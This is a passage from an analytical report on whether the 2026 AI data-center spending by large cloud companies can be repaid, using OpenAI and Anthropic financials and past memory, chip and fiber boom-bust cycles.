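The companies have also promised to spend heavily in later years. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its expected capital expenditure for 2026, and another $152 billion of obligations, including leases that haven't started. Meta owns 20 percent of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. The projects should cost $41 billion, so outside investors are putting up about $33 billion, which Meta will help repay through its rent. Most of that construction probably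 won't appear in Meta's capital expenditure.

### What one year's spending has to earn

The following illustrative calculation splits $730 billion, the middle of the range for 2026, the way Alphabet split its technical spending in the third quarter, with 65 percent for servers and networking equipment and 35 percent for data centers. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centers seven to 40. The calculation uses 20 years for data centers and assumes that investors want a return of 10 percent a year.

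An asset that costs *P*, lasts *n* years and has to return *r* a year must earn this much annually, after running costs:

*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

It works like the payment on a mortgage, which covers both the interest and a part of the loan.

| Asset | Cost | Life | Required each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $474.5 billion | 6 years | $109 billion |
| Buildings | $255.5 billion | 20 years | $30 billion |
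| **Total** | **$730 billion** | | **$139 billion** |
| Total if servers last 3 years | $730 billion | | $221 billion |

Customers would have to pay $139 billion a year for the equipment bought in 2026 alone, plus the cost of electricity, staff and repairs. If only three-quarters of the equipment is for AI, AI would have to bring in about $104 billion of the $139 billion.

Each further year of spending adds a similar charge. If the four companies spend $730 billion again in 2027, the requirement doubles to $278 billion. If they spend the $1 trillion Fitzgerald expects, it rises to about $329 billion. After six years at $730 billion a year, it would reach $834 billion. The servers' part would then stop growing, because each new set of servers would replace an old one. Equipment bought before 2026 must also earn a return.

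How long the servers last matters so much because they make up most of the cost and wear out, or go out of date, long before the buildings do. The lifespan a company assumes also affects its reported profit. Spreading $474.5 billion over six years reduces reported profit by $79 billion a year, and spreading the same amount over three years reduces it by $158 billion a year. A company that assumes six years but has to scrap its servers after three will have overstated its profit in the meantime.

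The calculation also assumes that the servers earn the same income every year, but newer chips do more work for the money, which normally lowers what customers will pay for old ones. If income from the servers fell by 30 percent a year, they would need to earn $203 billion in the first year instead of $109 billion, because by the sixth year they would earn only $34 billion. During the shortage, however, rental prices for older accelerators have risen. The investment looks much safer if that continues than if it ends when supply catches up.

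### Revenue from AI

Cloud revenue is growing fast. Microsoft's Azure grew 48 percent in the year to the third quarter. Andy Jassy told investors that AWS could grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its sales in two years. That forecast comes from the company selling the service.

Adding the AI developers' revenue to the cloud companies' would count much of the money twice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $58 of that for computing, the two companies together report $158 of revenue, but the bank has paid only $100.

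OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50 percent more than in the second, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, up 47 percent. The companies count revenue differently, since Anthropic includes all sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI includes only its share of some. Still, their combined revenue rose by nearly half in three months, so the growth didn't come only from customers switching between them.

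Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to file detailed accounts with the American securities regulator in a document called an S-1. The table uses figures from that filing as given in *Anthropic*, a profile by the market research firm Sacra. The computing costs for the first two quarters of 2026 are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
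|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.58 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

In 2025 Anthropic depended on investors to pay for its computing. By the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was twice its computing costs. That ratio fell in the third quarter because Anthropic ran short of capacity and rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, about half of its computing spending that quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Revenue rose by only about $1.25 for each extra dollar spent on computing between the two quarters. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the short-notice computing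 and $2 billion of charges for a donation program were the main reasons for its operating loss.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on computing. OpenAI's total costs are about $84 billion a year. Even if OpenAI spent all of that on computing, the two would pay at most $123 billion a year, less than the $139 billion that the equipment bought in 2026 has to earn. Some of that money goes to suppliers other than the four companies, and a large part of OpenAI's share comes from investors.

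The comparison makes the build-out look a little worse than it is, because much of the equipment bought in 2026 was not yet running in the third quarter, and OpenAI and Anthropic use only part of the world's AI computing. Still, it implies that the investment will pay off only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

OpenAI's recent figures are a warning that revenue might not grow fast enough to repay the build-out. The company ended September with about $50 billion of annualized revenue, an estimate of a year's sales based on current subscriptions and recent use. It ended November with the same amount, 20 percent below its plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The newspaper's sources blamed the disappointing debut of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model. If that is right, some customers may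 have preferred a rival. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Two months is also a short time, but companies that finance data centers on the assumption of rapid growth can't withstand many such pauses.

### How much of it comes from coding

Neither company publishes the share of its revenue that comes from coding. Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Anthropic's total annualized revenue that quarter was about $19 billion, so Claude Code brought in roughly an eighth of it. Coding's share was higher, because other companies also buy Claude's tokens for their coding tools, and it may have grown since. A Morningstar analyst calls Claude Code the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth.

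Employers spend much less on office workers who don't write code. For those with accounts on Claude Enterprise, the version for large organizations, the average is under $75 a month per person, Rijo reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). In its investor note *Anthropic* (2026), PitchBook considers the company's reliance on coding a risk, because revenue would suffer if business demand for coding stopped growing.

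*OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue for the first time in the third quarter, partly because of coding agents. Coding probably accounts for less than half of the company's revenue, because business customers also buy other things and consumers mostly pay for a chatbot.

On the generous assumption that coding brings in half of both companies' revenue, it would earn about $54 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. If the developers spent 58 percent of that on computing, as Anthropic did, data center owners would receive $31 billion, less than a quarter of what the equipment bought in 2026 has to earn. Coding revenue is therefore too small to repay the current build-out. It would have to grow several times over, or other uses of AI would have to supply most of the revenue.

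Falling costs for customers make this harder. Anthropic told investors that its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' costs per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, so customers who switch have to run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before. So far, growth has easily outweighed such cuts. Price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), but total revenue rose by $5.4 billion, probably mostly because of new customers and new uses.

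### What customers have promised to spend

Companies that already use AI have been rapidly increasing their budgets for it. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over 12 months. Together they provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each.

Little of this spending is guaranteed. About 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future services, less than 11 weeks of revenue at the third quarter's pace. That was $3 billion more than in June, and Anthropic is offering discounts to customers who commit to spending a minimum amount for several years.

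Large customers do leave Anthropic. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing product, according to Sacra. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few such decisions could noticeably reduce its revenue.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is 65 times what its customers have promised to spend. About half is due before 2031 and the rest by 2045. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic owes much of the money no matter how little its customers use.

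Anthropic's payments start at $70 billion in the year to September 2027 and then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. To keep earning $1.72 of revenue per dollar of computing, Anthropic would then need about $200 billion a year, three times its pace in the third quarter of 2026. That is possible for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in the previous year. But Anthropic expects its growth to slow, and it can't cancel the data centers if growth slows too much.

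OpenAI is more exposed. It has committed about $750 billion to computing by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. Spread evenly from 2027 through 2030, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualized revenue in November.

### The argument over a bubble

These commitments are also the best evidence against the claim that the four companies are building on speculation. A cloud company's order backlog is revenue that customers have signed for but the company hasn't yet earned. OpenAI and Anthropic have together signed for about $1.6 trillion of computing and infrastructure, and Google's cloud business alone is due to receive about $121 billion from Anthropic. The buyers have therefore taken on much of the risk that demand will fall short.

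This protects the cloud companies only while the buyers can pay. A long contract with a buyer whose income is uncertain is worth less than its face value. Two such buyers account for a very large sum in the backlogs, which are therefore riskier than they look. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion, it would have to raise most of the $190 billion a year for computing from investors. The cloud companies would then probably renegotiate and accept less money or later payment.

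Both developers have enough money to last for a while. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. It then raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company itself was offering 97 percent of the shares, so nearly all the proceeds went to it and not to earlier shareholders. Together, these funds would cover more than two years of its computing commitments without any revenue. OpenAI had over $130 billion in cash, enough to cover about three years of losses at the third quarter's rate. A sudden collapse therefore seems unlikely in 2027. These reserves also mean that data centers could stay full for years after it had become clear that revenue from customers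 would not repay their cost.

Critics also object that suppliers are financing their own customers. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts discussed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors. Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, therefore probably received more from OpenAI that year than OpenAI received from all its customers. Google likewise owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power.

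Such deals can make demand look larger than it is. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it on the cloud company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of extra sales although no outside customer has paid anything. The cloud company receives shares in return, so the deal may still be a good one. But if the shares become worthless, it will in effect have provided the computing for free. During the telecom boom of the late 1990s, equipment makers similarly lent customers the money to buy their equipment.

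This objection is weaker now than it was in 2025, at least for Anthropic. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, so customers could have covered its computing bills without help from Google. OpenAI still relies on investors for about half of its spending.

Defenders of the build-out also argue that more computing now goes to paying customers and less to research, which earns nothing directly. The rise in Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing seems to support them, but its costs do not. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026. That is about 27 percent of the $8.9 billion total for computing that Sacra's figures imply, or about 20 percent if Kahn's higher figure for research computing is right. Epoch AI's estimates put the share at about 40 percent in 2025.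 Kahn and Epoch AI may define the cost of serving customers differently, so the share may not have fallen, but there is no sign that it has risen.

Anthropic's revenue has therefore grown because customers pay far more for tokens than the tokens cost to produce. In the first half of the year, it earned nearly seven dollars for every dollar it spent on serving those tokens. The business could become very profitable if research spending levels off. But Zhang and colleagues found that customers care much more about a model's ability than about its price, so that spending probably can't level off soon. As long as competition requires the research, the price of tokens has to cover it as a running cost.

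### What "capacity constrained" means

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". This is good evidence that new data centers won't stand empty in the near future. Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for $5 billion of short-term computing is further evidence, since a company with idle accelerators would not have paid extra for more.

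However, whether demand exceeds supply depends on the price. Suppose a data center can supply 80 units of computing a day and charges $1 each, and customers want 100. The operator can truthfully say it is capacity constrained. But if each unit costs $1.50 to supply, including its share of the building, the servers and the research behind the model, the operator loses money on every sale. If it raised the price to $1.50 to cover its costs, and the price elasticity of demand were one, customers would want only 67 units and a sixth of the data center would be idle.

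Some AI services sell for less than their full cost. Meta told investors that its Muse AI is very expensive to run and will become profitable only after large efficiency gains, which it hopes will exceed tenfold within a year. OpenAI regained customers in 2026 partly through "aggressive price cuts", as Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), while its losses continued to grow. Those losses show that customers don't cover all of OpenAI's costs, but because they include research spending, they don't prove that it sells tokens for less than it costs to produce them.

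Anthropic's accounts suggest that the subsidy is not universal. The company charges more than enough to cover the cost of serving its customers and its research computing, and it was still short of capacity. Its customers, who include many businesses paying for coding, are therefore the best evidence that people want AI at a price that could repay the cost of the equipment. But this doesn't yet show that there are enough such customers to fill several trillion dollars' worth of data centers.

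If prices had to rise, a low price elasticity would help. In the example above, customers with an elasticity of 0.5 would still want 82 units at $1.50, and the data center would stay full. The short-run estimates for AI suggest that demand across the whole market is about that inelastic. This insensitivity to price makes a Jevons paradox unlikely, but it would let the industry charge more if all sellers raised prices together. A seller that raised prices alone would lose customers to its rivals, which were cutting prices in the second half of 2026.

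## How earlier chip shortages and construction booms ended

Old accelerators still rent for high prices because computing capacity is scarce. But goods that take years to produce often swing from shortage to glut, and a glut would lower those prices.

### From shortage to glut

FreightWaves' *What is the shipping cycle* explains that a ship can take two years to build, so owners who order when freight rates are high often receive their ships after the shortage has passed. A new memory factory takes longer, needing three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*.

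Suppose five companies make memory chips and can together produce 100 units a year. At $10 a unit, customers buy all 100, and the companies just cover their costs, including a normal profit. Then a new use for memory raises the amount customers would buy at $10 to 120 units. The price elasticity of demand is 0.5, and a new factory takes two years to build.

| Stage | Customers would buy at $10 | Capacity | Price | Revenue |
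|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 100 | 100 | $10.00 | $1,000 |
| Demand jumps | 120 | 100 | $14.40 | $1,440 |
| Two years later, the new factories open | 120 | 140 | $7.35 | $1,029 |
| Demand catches up | 140 | 140 | $10.00 | $1,400 |
| Two years after that | 169 | 140 | $14.64 | $2,050 |

The market needs only 20 more units, but at $14.40 a new factory looks very profitable, so each company adds 8 units. All 40 units arrive together, and the price falls by half. The producers sell 40 percent more memory than during the shortage but earn 29 percent less.

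The companies keep the new factories running at $7.35 because they have already paid for the buildings and that price still covers wages, materials and electricity. Nobody starts another factory at that price. If demand now grows by 10 percent a year, it catches up with supply after about 20 months. The companies start building only then, and the price is back above $14 before any new factory opens.

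A glut is not inevitable. If demand had also grown by 10 percent a year while the first factories were going up, customers would have wanted 145 units at $10, and the extra 40 units would have roughly met that demand. The outcome depends on how well each company predicts demand two years ahead and what its rivals are building.

In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) found that when dry bulk cargo ships had high earnings, investment in new ships was also high, and low returns followed. The pattern fits a model in which shipowners expect a jump in demand to last longer than it does and pay too little attention to the ships their competitors are ordering.

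### Orders that overstate demand

Producers judge demand partly from the orders they receive, which are least reliable during a shortage. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) showed that sensible buyers will order more than they need if they expect rationing. In the paper's model, a manufacturer that can't fill every order divides its output among buyers in proportion to their orders.

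For example, suppose two server makers each need 100 chips and the factory produces 150. If both order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200, it gets 100 and its rival gets 50. The rival then orders 200 too, and the factory has orders for 400 chips from customers who need 200.

Buyers limit how much they over-order because they might receive all the chips they ask for. Without rationing, a buyer who is unsure of its own sales should order enough chips to meet demand with probability *p*/(*p* + *h*), where *p* is the cost of being one chip short and *h* is the cost of having one left over. If a missing chip costs $9 and a spare one costs $1, the buyer should have enough chips 90 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues proved that buyers who expect rationing order more than this. A buyer who can cancel for free risks almost nothing by ordering extra.

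Goncalves (2002) points out in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* that long waits also inflate orders. A company that uses 1,000 server CPUs a month and waits one month for delivery needs 1,000 on order. If the wait grows to six months, as it did for some Intel processors in 2026, the company needs 6,000 on order, so it has to order 5,000 extra although it uses no more than before. When the wait returns to one month, it can stop ordering for five months.

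New capacity can therefore make orders disappear quickly. As deliveries speed up, buyers cancel orders they no longer need, then use up their stocks before buying again. Goncalves cites the network equipment maker Cisco, which wrote off more than $2.5 billion of inventory in 2001 after its resellers inflated their orders.

Suppliers can discourage over-ordering by dividing scarce goods according to past purchases, as General Motors did with its dealers. They can also require buyers to commit to purchases. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in which the buyer forecasts its needs 18 weeks ahead, may change the forecast by up to 30 percent after four weeks and by up to 15 percent four weeks later, and then has to buy the final amount.

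Over-ordering has returned in the present shortage. *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (Hwang, 2026), a client note from the market research firm Counterpoint, describes smartphone makers scrambling to double-order in 2026 and a risk of the same in servers.

### The DRAM boom of 2017–18

DRAM prices rose for about two years from mid-2016, and annual DRAM sales more than doubled, to about $100 billion in 2018. The contract price of a standard 8-gigabit chip, which large regular buyers negotiate with the manufacturer, fell from just over $8 in September 2018 to below $3 by July 2019.

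Cloud companies had bought a lot of memory, and in late 2018 they cut their orders to use up their stocks. Manufacturers were adding output at the same time, and smartphone sales were weak. The industry shipped more memory in 2019 than in 2018, but its revenue fell by more than a third.

The manufacturers' shareholders lost most from the fall in prices. Operating profit dropped 87 percent at SK Hynix in 2019 and about half at Samsung, but both companies still made money. Buyers had suffered earlier, when they paid two or three times the 2016 price.

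Rich customers do not necessarily make a shortage last. The cloud companies could easily have afforded more memory in 2018, but they stopped buying because they had enough.

### The shortage of 2020–22 and the glut of 2023

Carmakers canceled chip orders when the pandemic began and couldn't get their places in the queue back when car sales recovered. By one estimate, they lost 7.7 million cars and $210 billion of sales to the shortage in 2021. People working at home were also buying more computers, and accidents reduced supply. gadallon's *Ration(alizing) the Chip Shortage* lists a power failure in Texas that shut down NXP and Samsung factories, and a fire at Renesas, a Japanese company that makes chips mainly for cars.

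Buyers then made the shortage worse. Willy Shih, who teaches supply chain strategy at Harvard Business School, told Marketplace (2021) that notebook makers were ordering extra chips because chips were scarce. The National (2022) explained that each company in a supply chain may inflate the order it receives before passing it on. If three companies in a row each add 20 percent, an order for 100 chips becomes an order for 173.

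For most buyers the shortage lasted about two years. It ended in 2022, when sales of computers and phones fell while manufacturers and their customers still had large stocks. According to *DRAM Super-Cycle?* (Hutcheson, 2025), there were 31 weeks of memory in inventory in the first quarter of 2023, and conditions did not return to normal until 2024.

Stocks that large take a long time to clear. If manufacturers cut output by a quarter and sales stay flat, stocks shrink by one week's sales every four weeks, so clearing 20 weeks of stock takes 80 weeks. Samsung's chip business had an operating loss of about $11 billion in 2023, and SK Hynix and Micron lost about $6 billion each.

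The worst shortage was in chips for cars, mostly simple control chips, while the worst glut was in memory. Double ordering probably contributed to both, but the fall in demand for computers and phones would have hurt memory makers even if customers had ordered only what they needed.

The glut also helped cause the next shortage. In Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street thinks memory is AI’s golden ticket*, Shih recalls talking in about 2023 to an executive at an unprofitable memory maker who was waiting for a better point in the cycle to start a new factory. By 2026, Shih thought the right time to start had been when they spoke.

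### Fiber in the late 1990s

The American telecom boom began in 1997, after changes in technology and regulation, and the bust began in 2000, according to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003). IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) reports that telecom companies spent more than $100 billion on fiber-optic cable. Companies dug up the same streets in Washington so often that the mayor temporarily banned new trenches, according to Gerena (Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond).

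Fiber builders were responding more to a forecast of scarcity than to a long shortage. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fiber grew fivefold, and better equipment let each fiber carry about 100 times as much by sending many colors of light through it at once. According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, capacity therefore grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold.

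Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T, had estimated what the networks carried in 1997 and how fast each part was growing. Four years of growth at those rates gives the fourfold increase.

| Traffic | Share of bandwidth in 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
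| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **399** |

Many people in the industry believed that Internet traffic doubled every three or four months. A former head of the American telecom regulator repeated the claim in a book, but Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* points out that no hard data ever supported it. If Internet traffic had doubled every four months, it would have grown about 4,100-fold in four years, and total traffic would have grown about 410-fold. A 500-fold increase in capacity would then have been reasonable.

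In 2001, an estimated 95 percent of the fiber was dark, meaning no equipment was sending light through it, according to ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance*. If the networks had been full in 1997 and each kind of traffic had kept growing at the same rate, demand would have taken about eight more years to reach 2001 capacity.

Yet internet traffic kept doubling every year, and Odlyzko notes that total revenue from telecom services was still rising after the crash. The builders were right that demand would grow, but bad timing, falling prices and debt ruined many of them.

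Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 10 percent to build a line. In the first year it carries 10 units of traffic at $1 million each, which just covers the $10 million of interest. Traffic then doubles every year, but competition from other new lines cuts the price by 60 percent a year. Revenue falls to $8 million in the second year and $6.4 million in the third, so the company can't pay its lenders even though its traffic has quadrupled.

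If another company buys the line from the lenders for $13 million, its interest is only $1.3 million a year, so the same traffic at the same price earns it a good profit. Between 2000 and 2004, American companies sold international telecom networks worth over $30 billion for about $4 billion, or 13 cents on the dollar, according to an OECD estimate cited by Caslon.

The original investors, lenders and equipment makers bore the losses, while the new owners got cheap networks and Internet users got cheap bandwidth. Worldwide, the telecom industry had built up more than $1 trillion of debt, and its shares lost $4 trillion in value, according to Noam (2006). Investment fell by half before the industry stabilized in 2004. Shares in Corning, which makes optical fiber, fell from over $100 in October 2000 to about $2 two years later.

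### How the present differs

The growth of AI use is much better documented than the growth of the Internet was. Traffic on OpenRouter doubled about every ten weeks between February 2024 and October 2026, faster than even the mythical growth claimed for the Internet in the 1990s. But Odlyzko describes a second mistake, applying the Internet's supposed growth to the whole network when the Internet was only a tenth of it. OpenRouter is also a small part of its market, so its growth is a poor basis for deciding how many data centers the world needs.

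Many analysts expect the small number of memory makers to prevent another glut. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, and the market research firm IDC (2026) argues that the major makers have learned from past cycles and now deliberately limit output. The consultancy Bain (2023) similarly dismissed fears of lasting overcapacity in chips. The glut did pass, but memory makers lost billions that year. The same three companies also dominated the market in 2018. Having few rivals makes restraint easier, but each company still gains by expanding while the others hold back. Even Hwang, who is optimistic about memory prices, expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 percent between 2026 and 2028.

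Long contracts could slow a fall in prices. Hwang thinks they make a gradual decline unlikely for at least a year and a half from September 2026. In November 2025 Hutcheson doubted that such contracts would return, and predicted that they would not last if they did. Makers and buyers have since signed them, but nobody will know how well they hold until prices fall. A buyer that has promised to pay $14 for memory that rivals get for $7 has a strong reason to renegotiate, especially if the supplier wants its business in later years.

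HBM may also make the cycle milder. Hutcheson argues in *The HBM race* that buyers can't easily switch suppliers to get a lower price, because makers design most HBM for particular accelerators. But HBM and ordinary DRAM draw on the same supply of silicon wafers, so if HBM orders fell, manufacturers could make more ordinary DRAM and push down its price instead.

The largest buyers are also richer than the telecom companies were and pay for more of their equipment from their own cash flow, so a wave of bankruptcies among them is less likely. But they could still pause their orders, as the cloud companies did in 2018, and suppliers would then suffer even if every customer stayed solvent. AI developers with large fixed payments for computing are in a weaker position, more like the telecom company with the $100 million loan.

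Accelerators age faster than fiber. If companies stop buying, old chips go out of service within several years, so a glut of accelerators should clear sooner than the glut of fiber did. But the owner also has less time to wait for demand. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so an owner who had to wait eight years for demand would have nothing left to sell.

Much of the fiber aged badly too, so the difference is smaller than it looks. In a 2023 post on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers, Odlyzko wrote that his impression was that operators never lit much of the fiber from around 2000 because better fiber came on the market. Some operators pulled the new fiber through empty pipes they had buried during the boom. The closest equivalents to those pipes in AI are the buildings and power connections, which can serve several generations of chips.

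### What three episodes can prove

These three episodes are weak evidence that the present shortage will end in a glut. Even if only half of all shortages ended in one, three in a row would still happen one time in eight. The episodes are also not independent, because two involve the same memory makers within five years. In addition, people remember and study dramatic busts more than shortages that ended quietly.

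Shih says memory makers have repeated the pattern for 60 years, and he expects the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude". In *Memory Mania*, Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) also treated memory cycles as inevitable, but they argued in February that this boom was larger than earlier ones and could last longer than people expected. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of memory prices.

Past shortages are a poor guide to when this one will end. A shortage of this kind usually lasts a year or two, according to a Reuters report quoted on Hacker News' *Server DRAM prices surge 50% as AI-induced memory shortage hits hyperscalers*. DRAM prices for immediate purchase began to soar in May 2025, so this shortage was about 19 months old by December 2026. New factories will not produce in volume until late 2027 or 2028, Roytburg reports. The market research firm TrendForce expects prices to stabilize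 in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026). This timeline would fit the usual cycle but make the shortage longer than the previous two.

Internet traffic was real and doubled every year, but many of the companies that built networks for it still went bankrupt. That one case is enough to disprove the general rule, often used to defend the AI build-out, that a build-out must pay off if demand is real and growing.

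## The memory shortage in prices, output and factory plans

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate ordinary DRAM and also make nearly all the world's HBM. They can't quickly process more silicon wafers, the thin discs chips are made from, so to make more HBM they have to make less ordinary memory.

### How HBM displaces ordinary memory

The industry usually estimates that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. HBM chips need room for the vertical connections that link the chips in a stack, and one faulty chip can ruin the whole stack.

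Suppose a company processes 100 wafers a month and gets 3 units of ordinary memory from each, or 300 in all. If it moves 20 wafers to HBM, it makes 20 units of HBM and 240 of ordinary memory. Total output falls by 40 units, and the makers of phones, computers and ordinary servers have 60 fewer units to share. TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026) attributes the shortage to this shift to HBM, strong demand for AI servers and delays at new factories.

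Demand for ordinary DRAM, as well as HBM, is part of the explanation. In early 2026, as AI work shifted from training to inference, cloud companies turned from specialized AI servers toward general-purpose ones, according to DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). These servers use ordinary DRAM. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that HBM revenue in the third quarter nearly doubled from a year earlier, but that its share of all DRAM revenue fell. Brady Wang of Counterpoint attributed the demand for ordinary DRAM to AI agents, which need memory for their server CPUs and sandboxes.

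HBM's smaller revenue share doesn't mean that it used a smaller share of the wafers, because HBM prices missed the surge in 2026. Makers and buyers usually set them once a year. In the second quarter, they were even lower than a year earlier, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*.

By late 2026, ordinary DRAM was a more lucrative use of a wafer than HBM. Counterpoint's Hwang put DRAM at about $2 per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) in October and expected the newest HBM to approach $4. The wafer area needed for one gigabit of HBM could hold three gigabits of ordinary DRAM, worth $6. When DRAM cost 25 cents a gigabit, HBM needed to sell for only 75 cents to match its revenue per wafer. TrendForce had already found some ordinary server modules more profitable than HBM, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*.

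Accelerator makers therefore have to pay more for HBM in 2027 or risk memory makers using the wafers for ordinary memory instead. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects them to pay between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit. That is still below $6, but memory makers may accept less to keep a customer such as Nvidia.

### Prices and shipments since 2025

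Older products ran short first. Makers were ending production of DDR4, the previous generation of DRAM, in the first half of 2025, and buyers who still needed it could not get enough. Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* reports that price increases then spread to all ordinary DRAM, driven mainly by demand for server memory.

Large advance deals added to the pressure. OpenAI reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, about 40 percent of world output, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. OpenAI may never buy that much, but the news gave other buyers a reason to hurry.

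TrendForce's quarterly DRAM revenue figures start with its *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) and continue in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, DRAMeXchange's account of early 2026 and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 is calculated from growth rates.

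| Quarter | Change in contract price of ordinary DRAM | DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | not given | $41.4 billion |
| Fourth, 2025 | +45–50% | $53.6 billion |
| First, 2026 | +93–98% | $97.0 billion |
| Second, 2026 | +58–63% (forecast) | $154.7 billion |
| Third, 2026 | not given | $192.6 billion |
| Fourth, 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) | not yet known |

Micron's results support the forecast for the second quarter. The company's average DRAM price rose by a little over 60 percent in the quarter it reported in June, according to S&P Global (2026).

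Counterpoint's figures show DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 up 369 percent from a year earlier, or 4.69 times as high. Shipments, measured in bits, rose about 4 percent, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high (4.69/1.04), an increase of roughly 350 percent. People sometimes quote the 369 percent rise in revenue as the rise in price.

That calculation depends on an ambiguous number. Counterpoint's Jeongku Choi said shipments rose about 4 percent "in the quarter", which might mean since the second quarter. If shipments had grown by 20 percent over the year, the average price would be 3.9 times as high.

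Contract prices support the higher figure. Compounded, the increases in the table bring prices to between 4.4 and 4.8 times their starting level by the second quarter, before any rise in the third. These increases cover only ordinary DRAM, and the weaker price of HBM pulls the overall average down. The contract price of one common chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

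Memory makers supplied little extra memory when prices rose because they had no spare stock or factory space. TrendForce expected them to increase output in 2026 mainly by moving to newer processes, which fit more bits on each wafer.

By the fourth quarter prices were rising much more slowly, but an increase of 10 to 15 percent a quarter would still add about 60 percent in a year if it continued.

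### What memory adds to the cost of the build-out

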